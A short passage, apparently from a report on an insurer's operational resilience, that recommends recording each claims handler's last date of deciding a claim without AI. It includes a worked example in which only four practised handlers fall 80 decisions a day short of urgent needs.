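The date of last real use is the easiest measure to collect, because the insurer can take it from its ordinary work records. It should keep a date for each handler instead of one for the whole department. If only four of the 12 handlers have decided a claim without AI in the past 60 days, the insurer can count on those four for about 160 decisions a day, 80 fewer than the urgent claims alone require.
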